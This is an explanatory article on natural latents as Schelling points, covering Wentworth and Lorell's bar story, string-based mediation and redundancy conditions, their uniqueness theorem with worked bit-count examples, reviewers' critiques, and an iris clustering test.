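# Natural latents as Schelling points for communication between agents

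## What puzzle does the bar story pose?

A natural latent is a summary of several things that contains all the information they share and nothing else. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend), and David Lorell developed the idea as part of a theory of how different minds come to use the same concepts. In July 2024 they applied it to communication in *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* ("the bar post"). The post concerns two ideal reasoners who have to mean the same thing by a gesture. It proposes natural latents as their Schelling points, which are choices that people or agents can converge on without communicating because each expects the others to make them. Schelling points are named after the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked people where and when they would go to meet a stranger in New York if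 neither could contact the other. Many chose Grand Central station at noon.

### An order for "one of those"

The customer and the bartender in the story are both Solomonoff inductors, idealised and uncomputable reasoners that weigh every program that could have produced their data and favour the short ones. The customer, who is in a foreign country, points to an unfamiliar drink that another patron is having and asks for one of those. The bartender checks by pointing to a drawing of the same drink on the menu, and the customer confirms. The drink that arrives is what the customer expected.

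Pointing doesn't guarantee that result. A glass on a table belongs to many classes at once, such as blue drinks, drinks of 10 per cent alcohol, drinks with ice, and things within reach of the man by the window. Wentworth and Lorell imagine a customer who sorts drinks by colour and a bartender who sorts them by strength. The customer thinks it has ordered something blue, the bartender thinks it has taken an order for 10 per cent alcohol, and a pink drink of the right strength arrives. The drawing on the menu does little to prevent this, because it depicts a drink with the same colour and strength as the one on the table. Both parties can confirm the order in good faith and still mean different things.

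The customer and the bartender both want the customer to get a drink that holds no surprises, so their interests don't conflict and they only need to coordinate. With unlimited time, the bartender could learn the customer's category by holding up one drink after another and asking whether each counts. But this would take too many examples, which makes the problem one of Schelling's kind.

### How many examples a category takes

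*Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* ("the semantics post"), a June 2024 post on word meaning by Wentworth and Lorell, calculates how much information a child needs to learn a word. Suppose everything the child sees of an object arrives as a string of n bits. There are 2^n possible strings, and a category gives a yes or no for each, so there are 2^(2^n) possible categories. Picking one item out of M takes log₂ M bits of information, so picking one category takes 2^n bits. A labelled example ("this is a dog", "that isn't") supplies at most one bit.

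With three bits there are 8 strings and 256 categories. Each answer halves the candidates, so a learner who starts with no preference among them needs all 8 answers. Even a 17-by-17 grid of black and white dots holds 289 bits, which gives 2^289 possible patterns, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For a one-megabyte picture, *Natural Latents: The Concepts* (2024) puts the number of categories at 2^(2^8,000,000) and the number of examples at about 2^8,000,000. Allowing for borderline cases changes the figures but not the conclusion.

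Children need between one and five examples to learn a word. Someone points at a dog and says "dog", and after a few such occasions the child more or less grasps what other people mean by it. Wentworth had made the same argument in 2022, using a baby and an apple, in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP. He infers that nearly all the work of learning a word happens before the child hears it. The child has already noticed a small number of kinds of thing without any labels, and only has to work out which one the word refers to.

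To converse, people must also share their small stock of possible meanings. When Carol tells a story in which a fox jumps, Alice and Bob each use her words to update their own picture of the world, and the two updates must match in some sense for language to work. The semantics post calls such mental content "interoperable". The kinds of thing that words attach to must therefore be few enough that people can learn words from a handful of examples, rich enough for everyday vocabulary, and roughly the same for every speaker.

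The counting argument is sound, but it shows only that learners start with strong preferences among categories, not where those preferences come from. Human children share a type of brain and an evolutionary history, which might explain their agreement without much help from the structure of the world. The bar story removes most of this shared background. Its two characters share only some knowledge about bars, the sight of the same drinks and a preference for short programs, and the puzzle is whether that is enough for them to agree.

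### Same predictions, different insides

Two reasoners could learn everything there is to learn about the bar and still end up with different categories. As Wentworth and Lorell (2025) put it in *Natural Latents*, models can agree on every testable prediction and still have radically different internal structures, a point the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous.

*Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024) illustrates the point with two agents looking at the same list of numbers. Alice models the numbers as independent rolls of one biased die. Bob predicts them with a large and complicated neural network. They give the same odds on every bet they try to set up, so no observation will ever favour one model over the other. Yet Alice's model contains a quantity called the bias, and nothing among the numerical weights of Bob's network has that label. The customer and the bartender could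 likewise make identical forecasts about every glass in the room and have no category in common.

In practice, minds seem to agree more than this possibility would suggest. Wentworth and Lorell point out that language works at all, that neural networks apparently contain human concepts, and that engineers have succeeded in merging different networks into one. They think convergence is largely the default. But these examples are not enough to predict which concepts will carry over to a new mind. The theory of natural latents is meant to give conditions under which a concept must carry over.

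### What the length of a program leaves out

The two reasoners in the bar story use Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. A Solomonoff inductor considers every program whose output begins with the data seen so far, and gives a program of L bits the weight 2^(−L). Suppose the data are 0101010101. One program prints "01" forever. Another prints "01" five times, then only 1s. If the second program is 12 bits longer, it gets 1/4,096 of the weight of the first, so considering only these two programs, the inductor strongly expects the next digit to be 0. No computer can carry out the full procedure, because no general method can determine which programs will ever finish.

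The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. A string that repeats "01" half a million times is a million digits long but has very low complexity, because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million fair coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program can do much better than listing the flips. The conditional complexity, K(y|x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs y when given x. If x is the record of coin flips and y is the same record backwards, K(y) is still about a million bits, but K(y|x) is tiny because a short program can reverse any string.

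Most of the theory built on these definitions deals with the length and output of the shortest program, not its internal structure. For many purposes that is a strength, since the results hold however anyone writes the code, but it makes the theory of little help in explaining categories. Imagine a short program that reproduces everything the customer has seen. It may contain a routine that generates a certain blue drink, and it may run that routine once per glass, with a few extra bits each time for the fill level and the light. The routine is, in effect, the customer's category. The bartender's program may be equally short but arranged differently, and K measures only length, so it doesn't distinguish the two arrangements. To solve the puzzle, Wentworth and Lorell need a reason why a particular part of one reasoner's compressed description should match a part of the other's.

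### All and only the shared information

They had already worked out such a reason in terms of probability. For example, someone might roll a die of unknown bias Λ 1,000 times, in two batches of 500, X₁ and X₂. The bias is a latent, which means that nobody observes it directly but a model uses it to explain the observed rolls. Two of its properties matter here.

Mediation means that the two batches are independent given the latent Λ, which here is the bias: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ). Someone who doesn't know the bias can learn something about the second batch from the first, since a surplus of sixes in one makes a surplus in the other more likely. Once they know the bias, the first batch gives them no further information about the second, because the bias accounts for everything the two have in common.

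*Redundancy* means that either batch alone is enough to recover the bias approximately. In symbols, H(Λ | X₁) ≈ 0 and H(Λ | X₂) ≈ 0, where H(Λ | X) is the average uncertainty about Λ, in bits, left after seeing X. Five hundred rolls typically determine the frequency of each face to within about two percentage points, so the condition holds for the bias at a suitably coarse precision but fails for its later decimal places.

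A latent that satisfies both conditions, exactly or approximately, is a natural latent. Some near misses show what the conditions exclude. The answer to "does this die favour six?" is usually plain from either batch, but it fails mediation because it leaves out what the batches share about the other five faces. The complete record of the first batch passes mediation trivially but fails redundancy, because nobody could reconstruct it from the second. The exact tally of all 1,000 rolls fails both conditions. It fails redundancy because one batch does not reveal the total. It fails mediation because someone who knows the total can subtract the first batch's tally to get the exact tally of the second, so the batches are not independent given the total. *Natural Latents: The Math* (2023) makes a similar observation about average frequencies, and warns that the most subtle mistakes in using natural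 latents tend to involve this small remaining uncertainty.

Often no natural latent exists. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* uses the example of three flips of a biased coin. The bias mediates between the flips, but a single flip reveals far too little to determine it. A flip gives at most one bit of information, and knowing that bit does not make the flips independent. With 1,000 flips split into two batches, the bias is a natural latent. The choice of parts also matters for ordinary categories. One dog may have three legs, so not every dog reveals the general properties of dogs, but two random groups of a thousand dogs would give nearly the same picture.

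When a natural latent exists, it is in effect the only one. If two latents satisfy both conditions over the same parts, each determines the other, up to an error that depends on how well the conditions hold. Alice can apply this to Bob's neural network. If some pattern of activity in it mediates between the two batches, and either batch is enough to estimate that pattern, then the pattern encodes what she calls the bias, however strange the rest of the network may be. Natural latents qualify as Schelling points because of this near-uniqueness, and the bar post proves a counterpart for strings and programs.

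### The programme behind the post

Natural latents grew out of Wentworth's work on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that a wide range of minds in the same environment converge on roughly the same high-level concepts. In the AXRP interview, he divided the hypothesis into three claims. The first is that the physical world favours certain abstractions, which many kinds of agent will come to use. The second is that most human concepts are among them. The third is that these abstractions consist mostly of information that stays relevant at a distance, such as the speed of a gear rather than the jiggling of one of its atoms.

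His interest in the question comes from AI alignment. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks can sometimes reduce a network to a simpler circuit, but *Why Care About Natural Latents?* places most of the value in the harder task of matching something inside the network to something in the world that people also have a concept of. Human values raise the same difficulty. People cared about things like their friends, handsome trees and British pantomime long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. To act on those values, an AI system needs its own version of the concepts they are expressed in. Translation between the two sets of concepts should be possible if the hypothesis is true, but there may be no faithful translation if it is false.

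The programme's earlier mathematics drew sharp criticism in 2023. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who shared the programme's ambition, called Wentworth's technical ideas "oversold and underwhelming". After many hours on one central theorem, he found that it applied only to infinite collections of variables, so it could not explain a concept such as "window", because there are finitely many windows. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner had made a similar complaint in a longer review shortly before. They argued that theorems about infinite distance miss the abstractions people use, such as the speed of a gear, which matters to someone a few feet away but is lost in noise at the distance of another galaxy. They also noted that several of the programme's main claims had no theorem behind them and that major experiments had yet to appear. Wentworth accepted much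 of this, including the point about infinite limits, and later conceded that the finite case had proved harder than he expected.

Natural latents addressed that point. *Natural Latents: The Math*, published at the end of 2023, describes the new framework as handling approximation well, "a major piece missing previously". Its theorems apply to finite systems and state their errors in bits. The programme spent most of 2023 and 2024 on natural latents, according to the 2025 edition of *The Plan*, its regular progress report.

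Another of the reviewers' objections applies to both the old and new definitions. Whether mediation and redundancy hold can depend on how the system is divided into parts. For two particles that always sit on the same side of a line, the two positions share information, but the midpoint and the distance between the particles may share none. Wentworth replied that locality in space and time gives all agents a strongly preferred way to divide up the world. Jenner was tentatively sceptical, since physicists use both descriptions. In the bar post, the parts are individual drinks, and Wentworth and Lorell assume that the customer and the bartender already agree on what counts as one drink, which they regard as the crudest simplification in their account.

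## Why must two agents' summaries of the same things match?

Once the customer and the bartender agree on what counts as one drink, each can record everything they have seen of each drink as a string of bits. Call these strings x₁, …, xₙ, and suppose for now that every drink is of the same kind, since sorting a mixed collection takes a further argument. Each agent looks for a summary of what the strings have in common. The bar post proves that if both summaries are natural latents, a short program converts either into the other. The two agents then have nearly the same information about that kind of drink, even if they store it differently.

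### The two conditions for strings

A fixed string has no probabilities, so Wentworth and Lorell restate mediation and redundancy in terms of description length. Both agents use the same universal computer, TM, which can run any program. TM takes a summary Λ and details φᵢ, and outputs the observation xᵢ. For several glasses of the same drink, Λ would be something like the recipe, and φᵢ would describe the fill level, the light and the straw's position in glass i.

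Mediation holds to within ε bits if the summary and all the details together, (Λ, φ₁, …, φₙ), are at most ε bits longer than the shortest such description of all n strings. Redundancy holds to within ε′ bits for a summary Λ′ if, for each string xᵢ separately, there are details φ′ᵢ that make (Λ′, φ′ᵢ) at most ε′ bits longer than the shortest description of xᵢ alone. The theorem is that

K(Λ′|Λ) ≤ O(ε + ε′ + log K(x)),

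where x stands for all n strings together and O(…) means "at most some constant multiple of". In words, a short program can compute any summary that satisfies redundancy from any summary that satisfies mediation.

The conditions differ in how often they count the summary's length. Mediation counts it once, however many strings there are. A fact about a single drink therefore adds the same length whether it is in Λ or in that drink's details, but a fact about several drinks has to go into Λ, because otherwise it would be repeated in each of those drinks' details. Redundancy counts the whole summary as part of every string's description, so a fact about all the drinks adds no extra length, but a fact about only one of them makes the descriptions of the others longer than necessary.

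Either condition is easy to satisfy alone. For mediation, Λ can be the shortest program for the entire collection, and φᵢ can be the number i, which picks out the right string. For redundancy, Λ′ can be empty, and φ′ᵢ can be the shortest program for xᵢ.

### An example with 13,000 bits

Let Λ be 10,000 random bits, and let each of three strings consist of Λ followed by 1,000 fresh random bits. The shortest description of all three strings takes about 13,000 bits, with 10,000 for the shared part and 1,000 for each ending. The shortest description of any one string takes about 11,000. The table compares five possible summaries, ignoring a few bits of bookkeeping.

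| Summary | Bits to describe all three strings | Excess over 13,000 (mediation error) | Bits to describe one string, at worst | Excess over 11,000 (redundancy error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33,000 | 20,000 | 11,000 | 0 |
| First half of Λ | 23,000 | 10,000 | 11,000 | 0 |
| Λ | 13,000 | 0 | 11,000 | 0 |
| Λ and the ending of x₁ | 13,000 | 0 | 12,000 | 1,000 |
| All three strings | 13,000 | 0 | 13,000 | 2,000 |

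If the summary contains only half of Λ, the other 5,000 bits have to appear in all three sets of details, which adds 10,000 bits to the total. If the summary includes the ending of x₁, the joint description is no longer than before, but anyone describing x₂ alone has to include 1,000 bits that have nothing to do with it.

Λ written backwards and Λ with every 0 and 1 swapped also have no error in either column. The customer might hold one of these and the bartender the other, and a very short program would convert between them. Small errors make the conversion program only slightly longer. If the bartender's summary lacks the last 20 bits of Λ, those bits appear three times in the details instead of once in the summary, which gives a mediation error of 40 bits. A program that computes the full Λ from the bartender's summary only needs to include the missing 20 bits.

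### Why the theorem holds

*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, an earlier post in the series, compares the mediating summary to a pipe. If information can pass between two observations only through the pipe, anything present in both must have gone through it. To prove this for strings, Wentworth and Lorell use the chain rule, K(a, b) = K(a) + K(b|a), which holds up to an error of order log K(a, b). This means that describing the pair takes about as many bits as describing a and then describing b to someone who already has a.

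Mediation makes the strings nearly independent given Λ. The trivial solution describes the whole collection in about K(x) bits, so a description that satisfies mediation has at most about K(x) + ε. The details φᵢ are enough to get xᵢ from Λ, so K(xᵢ|Λ) is at most about the length of φᵢ. Adding these up gives

K(Λ) + K(x₁|Λ) + … + K(xₙ|Λ) ≤ K(x) + ε + O(log K(x)).

By the chain rule, K(x) is at most about K(Λ) + K(x|Λ). Subtracting K(Λ) from both sides leaves

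K(x₁|Λ) + … + K(xₙ|Λ) ≤ K(x|Λ) + ε + O(log K(x)).

Someone who already has Λ therefore saves at most about ε bits by describing the strings together instead of one at a time.

Redundancy means that Λ′ can be computed from any single string with little extra information, because a string has few programs close to the shortest possible length. Someone who has xᵢ can find a particular one of its shortest programs by running all programs of that length in parallel and listing the ones that output xᵢ in the order they finish. Specifying the length and the program's place in the list takes O(log K(xᵢ)) bits. A program up to ε′ bits longer than the shortest takes up to about ε′ more bits to specify. The pair (Λ′, φ′ᵢ) is such a program and includes Λ′, so K(Λ′|xᵢ) ≤ ε′ + O(log K(xᵢ)).

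Suppose that both conditions hold exactly but Λ′ contains 500 bits of information that Λ lacks. Both x₁ and x₂ contain those bits, because a short program can compute Λ′ from either string. Someone who has Λ and describes the two strings separately therefore describes the same 500 bits twice, and would save 500 bits by describing the strings together. This contradicts mediation, which implies that describing them together saves almost nothing once Λ is known. With the errors included, the same reasoning gives K(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε + 2ε′ + O(log K(x)). The argument works with any two of the strings.

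The logarithmic term makes the theorem uninformative about small summaries. In the example, log₂ K(x) is about 14, and nobody has stated the constant that multiplies it. The theorem is useful for a summary of 10,000 bits but not for one of 10 bits. Wentworth and Lorell note that they are mainly interested in large, rich observations, and a drink in full view would be one. Also, no procedure can find the shortest description of every string, so in general nobody could check that a summary meets the conditions.

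The bar post sets out the proof in diagrams. Each node is a string, and a diagram holds to within ε bits if describing every string from its parents takes, in total, at most ε bits more than describing all the strings together. The proof follows the same steps as the one in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, which uses entropies instead of program lengths. The diagrams are a string version of Bayesian networks, which show which variables depend directly on which. *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* (2008) had already replaced statistical independence with its counterpart for strings, to infer causal links between single objects without repeated samples. A reviewer on LessWrong, the forum that carried the post, had not seen the string version before and found it interesting in itself.

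### The smallest and the largest summary

In the theorem, Λ and Λ′ can be different strings that each satisfy one condition. If Λ satisfies both conditions, it is a natural latent over the strings, and three results follow.

Minimality means that a short program can compute Λ from any other summary that satisfies mediation, so Λ is the smallest of them. In the example, both summaries longer than Λ contain it. Maximality means that a short program can use Λ to compute any other summary that satisfies redundancy, so Λ is the largest of these, just as the first half of Λ is contained in the whole. Isomorphism follows when the customer and the bartender each have a summary that satisfies both conditions, because a short program can then compute either summary from the other. Wentworth and Lorell published a theorem in 2025 that gives a similar guarantee for agents that reason with probabilities.

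These results do not depend on how an agent finds its summary. One agent might start with a complete description of the drinks and remove everything not needed to account for what they share. Another might start with nothing and add whatever it can recover from every drink. If the strings have a natural latent, both agents arrive at it without communicating, as a Schelling point requires.

### When the strings have no natural latent

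Strings picked at random almost certainly share no information, so no substantial summary satisfies both conditions. The empty summary does, but it is useless as a category. Strings that do share information may have no natural latent, not even an empty one. Let A, B and C be random blocks of 1,000 bits each, and let x₁ be AB, x₂ be BC and x₃ be CA. Mediation requires the summary to include all three blocks, because each is in two of the strings, but redundancy excludes them all, because none is in all three. A natural latent can exist only if all the strings contain whatever any two of them share.

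Two strings can share information that no summary captures. Suppose one is a random string of 10,000 bits and the other is a copy in which each bit independently has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. Someone who has one string needs about 5,300 fewer bits to describe the other. This saving, K(x₁) + K(x₂) − K(x₁, x₂), is the algorithmic mutual information, and *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2010) compares it with Claude Shannon's measure for random variables. But someone who sees only one string can't tell where the errors are, so two people with one string each have no sizeable part in common that they could both write down.

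In 1973, Peter Gács and János Körner asked how much two people can agree on if each sees only one of two related sources and they cannot communicate. The answer is now called the Gács–Körner common information. For noisy copies like these, it is close to zero per bit, although the mutual information is large. For two strings, a natural latent exists only when the common information is about as large as the mutual information. In the 13,000-bit example, both are about 10,000 bits for any two of the strings.

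Noise is a problem for the bar story because no two views of a drink are identical, but it doesn't always destroy a natural latent. Suppose each string repeats every bit of Λ 101 times, and each repetition has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. A majority vote over each block of 101 then almost always recovers Λ from any one string, so Λ is a natural latent again. Likewise, each drink has to provide much more evidence about the recipe than its peculiarities can obscure.

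### A proposed construction and its repair

The LessWrong reviewer came to think better of natural latents because the theory carries over from ordinary probability to algorithmic information theory, the study of program length. This suggested to the reviewer that the concept was more than a by-product of treating Bayesian networks as the right way to describe the world. But the reviewer said the post lacked "any rigorous examples or existence proofs" of natural latents over strings. The reviewer tentatively suggested making some by running a complex program Λ, which finishes on every input, on several long random strings φ₁, …, φₙ. The reviewer guessed that, with high probability, Λ is a natural latent over the outputs.

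This guess is wrong for some programs. Suppose Λ contains a fixed random pad of 10,000 bits and flips each input bit where the pad has a 1 (XOR). The outputs are then as random as the inputs, and nobody can recover the pad from them. Any one output takes 10,000 bits to describe directly but 20,000 through Λ, so redundancy fails by 10,000 bits. Mediation, as the bar post defines it, fails by the same amount, since three outputs take 30,000 bits directly and 40,000 through Λ. The outputs share no information, and their only natural latent is the empty one.

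The construction does ensure independence. Moniri's slides, *Algorithmic Causal Inference*, state a theorem that strings satisfy the algorithmic Markov condition if short programs compute them from parent strings and independent random inputs. Here, the condition means that the outputs are independent given Λ, which is true even for the program with the pad. However, the construction does not guarantee that each output reveals Λ.

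Adding that requirement, K(Λ|xᵢ) ≈ 0 for every i, fixes it, provided that Λ contains no wasted code. A very short program can then compute Λ from xᵢ, so K(xᵢ) ≈ K(Λ, xᵢ) ≈ K(Λ) + K(xᵢ|Λ). Describing Λ first and then the remaining details is close to the shortest way to describe xᵢ, so redundancy holds. For all the strings together, independence gives K(x) ≈ K(Λ) + K(x₁|Λ) + … + K(xₙ|Λ), so mediation also holds.

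The 13,000-bit example meets the requirement in the simplest way, because every string begins with Λ. It works for almost any choice of random bits, because hardly any random string can be compressed by much. Natural latents over strings are therefore easy to construct, but no theorem about program length can establish whether the strings that real drinks produce are of this type.

### Shared information and pattern

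The reviewer also saw a resemblance to sophistication, an older measure that separates the pattern in a single string from its noise. In *Complexity, Depth, and Sophistication*, Koppel describes it as the size of the "projectible" part of a string's minimal description and a formal measure of how much planning went into the string. Both ideas divide a shortest description into a part that matters and a part that is random.

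Sophistication and the natural latent can give very different answers. Each string in the 13,000-bit example is 11,000 random bits, so its sophistication is close to zero, yet the natural latent over the three strings has 10,000 bits. The first 10,000 bits of x₁ can be distinguished from the rest only by comparing x₁ with another string. A natural latent captures what several things share, whether or not the shared part has any pattern of its own. So the customer and the bartender could not get a category from a single unfamiliar drink by this method. They need at least two examples, although nobody has to label them.

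In December 2025 Daniel C, a master's student in applied mathematics, extended the string approach from observations to whole world models. *Abstraction as a generalization of algorithmic Markov condition* addresses the earlier work's assumption that the world has already been divided into separate strings. The post treats each agent's world model as a function from observations to predictions or actions. Daniel C then looks for the shortest joint description of several such functions as a network of smaller ones. If two agents' models both use the same smaller function, such as one that forms beliefs about strawberries, that function is a concept they share, even if they draw different conclusions from it. The definition depends only on what the models output for each input, so it would apply to a model whose inner workings nobody understands. Daniel C does not prove that such networks exist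 for realistic models.

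## How would the two agents arrive at the same categories?

Suppose the bar sells only shots of vodka. The customer and the bartender still need to agree on what counts as a shot of vodka, so that what the bartender pours as one is also one to the customer. Both have seen the shots already on the tables, x₁, …, xₙ. The customer has found a natural latent Λ over them and the bartender has found a natural latent Λ′, so a short program converts either latent into the other.

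To pour a new shot, the bartender in effect runs Λ′ on new random details, which determine things like the exact fill level. The new string xₙ₊₁ is built the same way as the others, so Λ′ is a natural latent over the longer list too. Λ is too, because it contains nearly the same information as Λ′.

In the 13,000-bit example, Λ has 10,000 bits, and each shot adds 1,000 of its own. Someone who knows three shots needs only about 1,000 more bits to describe a fourth, whereas an unrelated random string of the same length takes 11,000. A Solomonoff inductor halves a string's weight for every extra bit needed to describe it, so the customer considers the fourth shot about 2^10,000 times as likely as any particular unrelated string, though it still can't predict the fill level.

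Each shot's details must be independent of the other shots' details. If the bartender copied the first shot exactly, the two would share 1,000 bits that the other shots lack, and the four strings would no longer have an exact natural latent. The two agents agree on both what can vary between shots and what must stay the same.

### Eight glasses of three kinds

In a bar with a longer menu, the agents must also work out which glasses belong together. Wentworth and Lorell's example has eight glasses. One string, Λa, is a natural latent over glasses 1, 2, 5 and 7. Another, Λb, is a natural latent over glasses 3 and 4, and Λc is one over glasses 6 and 8. Glasses of different kinds share no information. Each agent looks for a set of summaries, and an assignment of every glass to one of them, that meet three conditions:

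- Mediation within each kind: the summary and the details of all glasses of that kind together are close to the shortest description of those glasses.
- Redundancy within each kind: the summary and the details of any one glass are close to the shortest description of that glass.
- Independence across kinds: all the summaries and details together are close to the shortest description of the whole collection.

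Suppose each summary has 10,000 bits and each glass adds 1,000. The shortest description of all eight glasses takes 38,000 bits. An agent that split the first group into {1, 2} and {5, 7} would store Λa twice, violating independence and raising the total to 48,000 bits. An agent that merged {3, 4} with {6, 8} would need a summary containing both Λb and Λc. That summary would violate redundancy, and describing glass 3 would take 21,000 bits instead of 11,000.

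At most one grouping of the glasses can meet the three conditions. Two glasses that share information must be in the same group, because otherwise independence fails. Any two glasses in the same group must share information, because each reveals the group's non-empty summary. An agent can therefore find the grouping, if one exists, by drawing a line between every two glasses that share information and treating each connected cluster as a group. Both agents will find the same grouping separately, and the theorem for a single kind then matches their summaries group by group.

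Pointing at one glass is enough because both agents have the same three groups. Of the 256 possible sets of glasses, 128 contain glass 7, so the gesture alone could not show which set was meant. With the shared groups, it only has to pick out one of three. The bartender finds glass 7 in the first group and makes a drink from Λa.

Wentworth and Lorell treat the drawing on the menu as another product of Λa, but a drawing shows a drink's colour and not its taste, so it might contain only 6,000 of the 10,000 bits. If the agents counted it as a fifth member of the group, the group would have no natural latent, because the glasses share 4,000 bits that the drawing lacks. The drawing can still confirm the order if the agents form their groups from glasses alone and then match the drawing to the one group it shares any information with.

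The uniqueness argument also assumes a clear division between sharing information and sharing none. Wentworth and Lorell say they have not worked out what happens when the division is unclear. They expect small differences in sorting to matter little, since the proof that two summaries match needs only two glasses. If the bartender left glass 5 out of the first group, it could still get Λa from glasses 1, 2 and 7.

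### Drinks that overlap

Suppose a mojito and a mint julep share only mint, the julep and an old fashioned share only bourbon, and the mojito and the old fashioned share nothing. The julep overlaps with both of the other drinks, so all three would have to be in one group. But that group has no natural latent, because each ingredient is in two of the drinks and missing from the third, like the letters in the strings AB, BC and CA, so the method yields no categories.

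Nested kinds cause the same problem. Suppose two glasses of gin and two of whisky all share 5,000 bits about spirits. The gins share a further 3,000, the whiskies share a different 3,000, and each glass adds 1,000 of its own. The shortest description of all four takes 15,000 bits. Separate groups for gin and whisky take 20,000, because both summaries include the facts about spirits. A single group needs a summary that covers both gin and whisky, so each glass takes 12,000 bits to describe instead of 9,000.

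Most things in a real bar overlap in some such way. Nearly every drink is a liquid in a glass, which alone would connect them all. Wentworth and Lorell concede that simple groupings look unlikely in a complicated world, but answer that the agents already know a great deal. In their formal version, the computer that runs the descriptions can access a database of the agents' other knowledge, and only information missing from the database counts towards a description's length.

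This repairs both examples. If the database covers spirits in general, the shared 5,000 bits no longer count, so the gins and the whiskies are independent of each other and the two groups meet every condition. If it covers mint and bourbon, each cocktail needs only a brief reference to its ingredients, so the mojito, the julep and the old fashioned become almost independent. Further glasses of each could then form their own groups.

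Too much background knowledge has the opposite effect. If the database also contains a full account of gin, two glasses of gin share only a short reference to that account, and a summary that small is too small for the theorem's guarantee to apply. The agents therefore have to rely on the same background knowledge. In the bar story, the drink is unfamiliar to the customer but presumably familiar to the bartender, who must set that familiarity aside to find the same category as the customer.

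Wentworth and Lorell say that each agent should use only knowledge it expects the other to have. Their best guess is that natural latents organise most of this knowledge too, so the agents can coordinate on it in the same way. That still leaves the question of how they coordinated on whatever they shared first. The LessWrong reviewer found the overall argument somewhat compelling but wanted further justification for the claim that background knowledge explains the simple structure. The request is reasonable because, although the spirits example proves that conditioning can restore a clean grouping, nobody has shown that it usually does.

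Some natural kinds fit the claim well. Given general knowledge of the world, trees of one species are roughly independent once their shared genome is known, and a moderate sample of trees is enough to estimate that genome. Long before anyone sequenced DNA, people could infer that something carried this shared information. A cocktail recipe plays a similar role for the drinks made from it, although bartenders also borrow from one another's recipes.

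### Groups within groups

In a footnote, Wentworth and Lorell remark that a natural latent over several strings is also a natural latent over any two or more of them. A commenter doubted this because two members of a group can have more in common than the whole group does. A summary of what all four glasses share might then omit something that glasses 1 and 2 share, and mediation would fail for that pair. The reply was that this cannot happen in a set that has a natural latent, because whatever any two members share must be in all of them.

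The answer is right, but only because both conditions hold. In the 13,000-bit example, a summary made up of all three strings satisfies mediation over the three. That summary is 1,000 bits too long for the first two alone, because it includes the ending of the third. So the commenter was correct that mediation alone does not carry over to subsets.

Robert Adragna raised a related problem in a comment on the series' earlier discussion of dogs. Any collection of dogs has an enormous number of subsets, and the members of a subset often have something extra in common. Grey dogs with three legs have those two traits in common, along with everything that all dogs share, which suggests a further natural latent, "dog + three legs + grey". An AI system could not learn every such combination, so Adragna asked what principle determines which ones it learns.

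Description length gives part of an answer. Suppose grey three-legged dogs turn up at random. Grouping them saves the few bits per dog that record colour and number of legs, but listing which dogs belong to the group takes about as many bits, so the description gets no shorter. Poodles have much more in common, perhaps thousands of bits each, and marking a dog as a poodle takes only a few. Grouping dogs by breed therefore shortens the description, and it gives dogs the same nested structure as the gins and whiskies. With that structure, the bar post's method finds breeds if the agents already know about dogs in general, and otherwise finds nothing. It can't treat "dog" and "poodle" as categories at two levels, though Wentworth and Lorell mention hierarchies of natural latents as a possibility.

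### Where the separate glasses come from

The solution assumes that the customer and the bartender observe the same glasses, that both have already divided the bar into individual drinks, and that both are looking for a grouping of this form. The last assumption matters more than it seems to. A customer who sorts drinks by colour is not looking for natural latents, so the theorem doesn't show that their categories will match the bartender's. Solomonoff induction doesn't force an agent to look for natural latents either, since an inductor can make all its predictions without sorting anything. Sorting by exact alcohol content would also give both agents a single definite grouping, but they would have to settle on that feature beforehand. The case for natural latents is that they don't require such an agreement.

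The division into drinks has a counterpart in Wentworth and Lorell's later 2025 theorem for agents that reason with probabilities. Its mediation condition uses the same list of parts for both agents.

*Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* sketches how agents might arrive at separate objects without assuming them. A teacup in a simulation is a set of particles, each with a position and an orientation at every moment. If the cup is rigid, the arrangement of the particles relative to one another, which is the cup's geometry, never changes and can be seen at any single moment. If the cup moves randomly for long enough, the geometry is also the only thing about its early state that helps predict its late state. The geometry is therefore a natural latent over moments. The cup's trajectory is a natural latent over particles, because anyone who knows the geometry can work out the path of the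 whole cup from the path of any one particle.

Wentworth and Lorell guess that nouns such as "teacup" refer to clusters of similar geometries and that verbs refer to clusters of similar trajectories, such as "free fall". They present this as a sketch with large gaps. One gap is that the definition produces a single geometry for all the rigid objects present, so a bar full of glasses would count as one object.

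### A test on iris flowers

The semantics post identifies clusters by what the features of a single thing have in common, whereas the bar post looks for what several glasses have in common. A flower's petal length, for instance, helps predict its petal width mainly because both depend on the species. A cluster label is a natural latent over the features if the features are independent within each cluster and an agent can still tell which cluster a flower belongs to when it ignores any one feature. This redundancy condition is weaker than the bar post's, which requires every string to reveal the summary on its own.

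Lorell tested the method on a well-known dataset that gives the length and width of the sepals and petals of about 150 iris flowers. He used a standard program that sorts data into clusters and describes each cluster with bell curves (a mixture of Gaussians). He ran it twice with different starting values, once for Alice and once for Bob. The table gives the results in bits.

| | First run | Second run |
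|---|---|---|
| Information about the label lost by ignoring one feature, summed over the four | 0.168 | 0.246 |
| Uncertainty about the label given all four features | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| Bound on uncertainty about the label given the other run's label | 0.366 | 0.444 |
| Measured uncertainty given the other run's label | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| Uncertainty about the label with no information | 1.570 | 1.571 |

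Each bound adds that run's redundancy errors to the 0.099 bits from each of the two runs. For the first run, this gives 0.168 + 0.099 + 0.099 = 0.366 bits. The measured mismatch of 0.222 bits is well within both bounds and is about a seventh of the label's total uncertainty. With three clusters of equal size, a mismatch this large would mean that the two runs disagree on roughly three flowers in a hundred.

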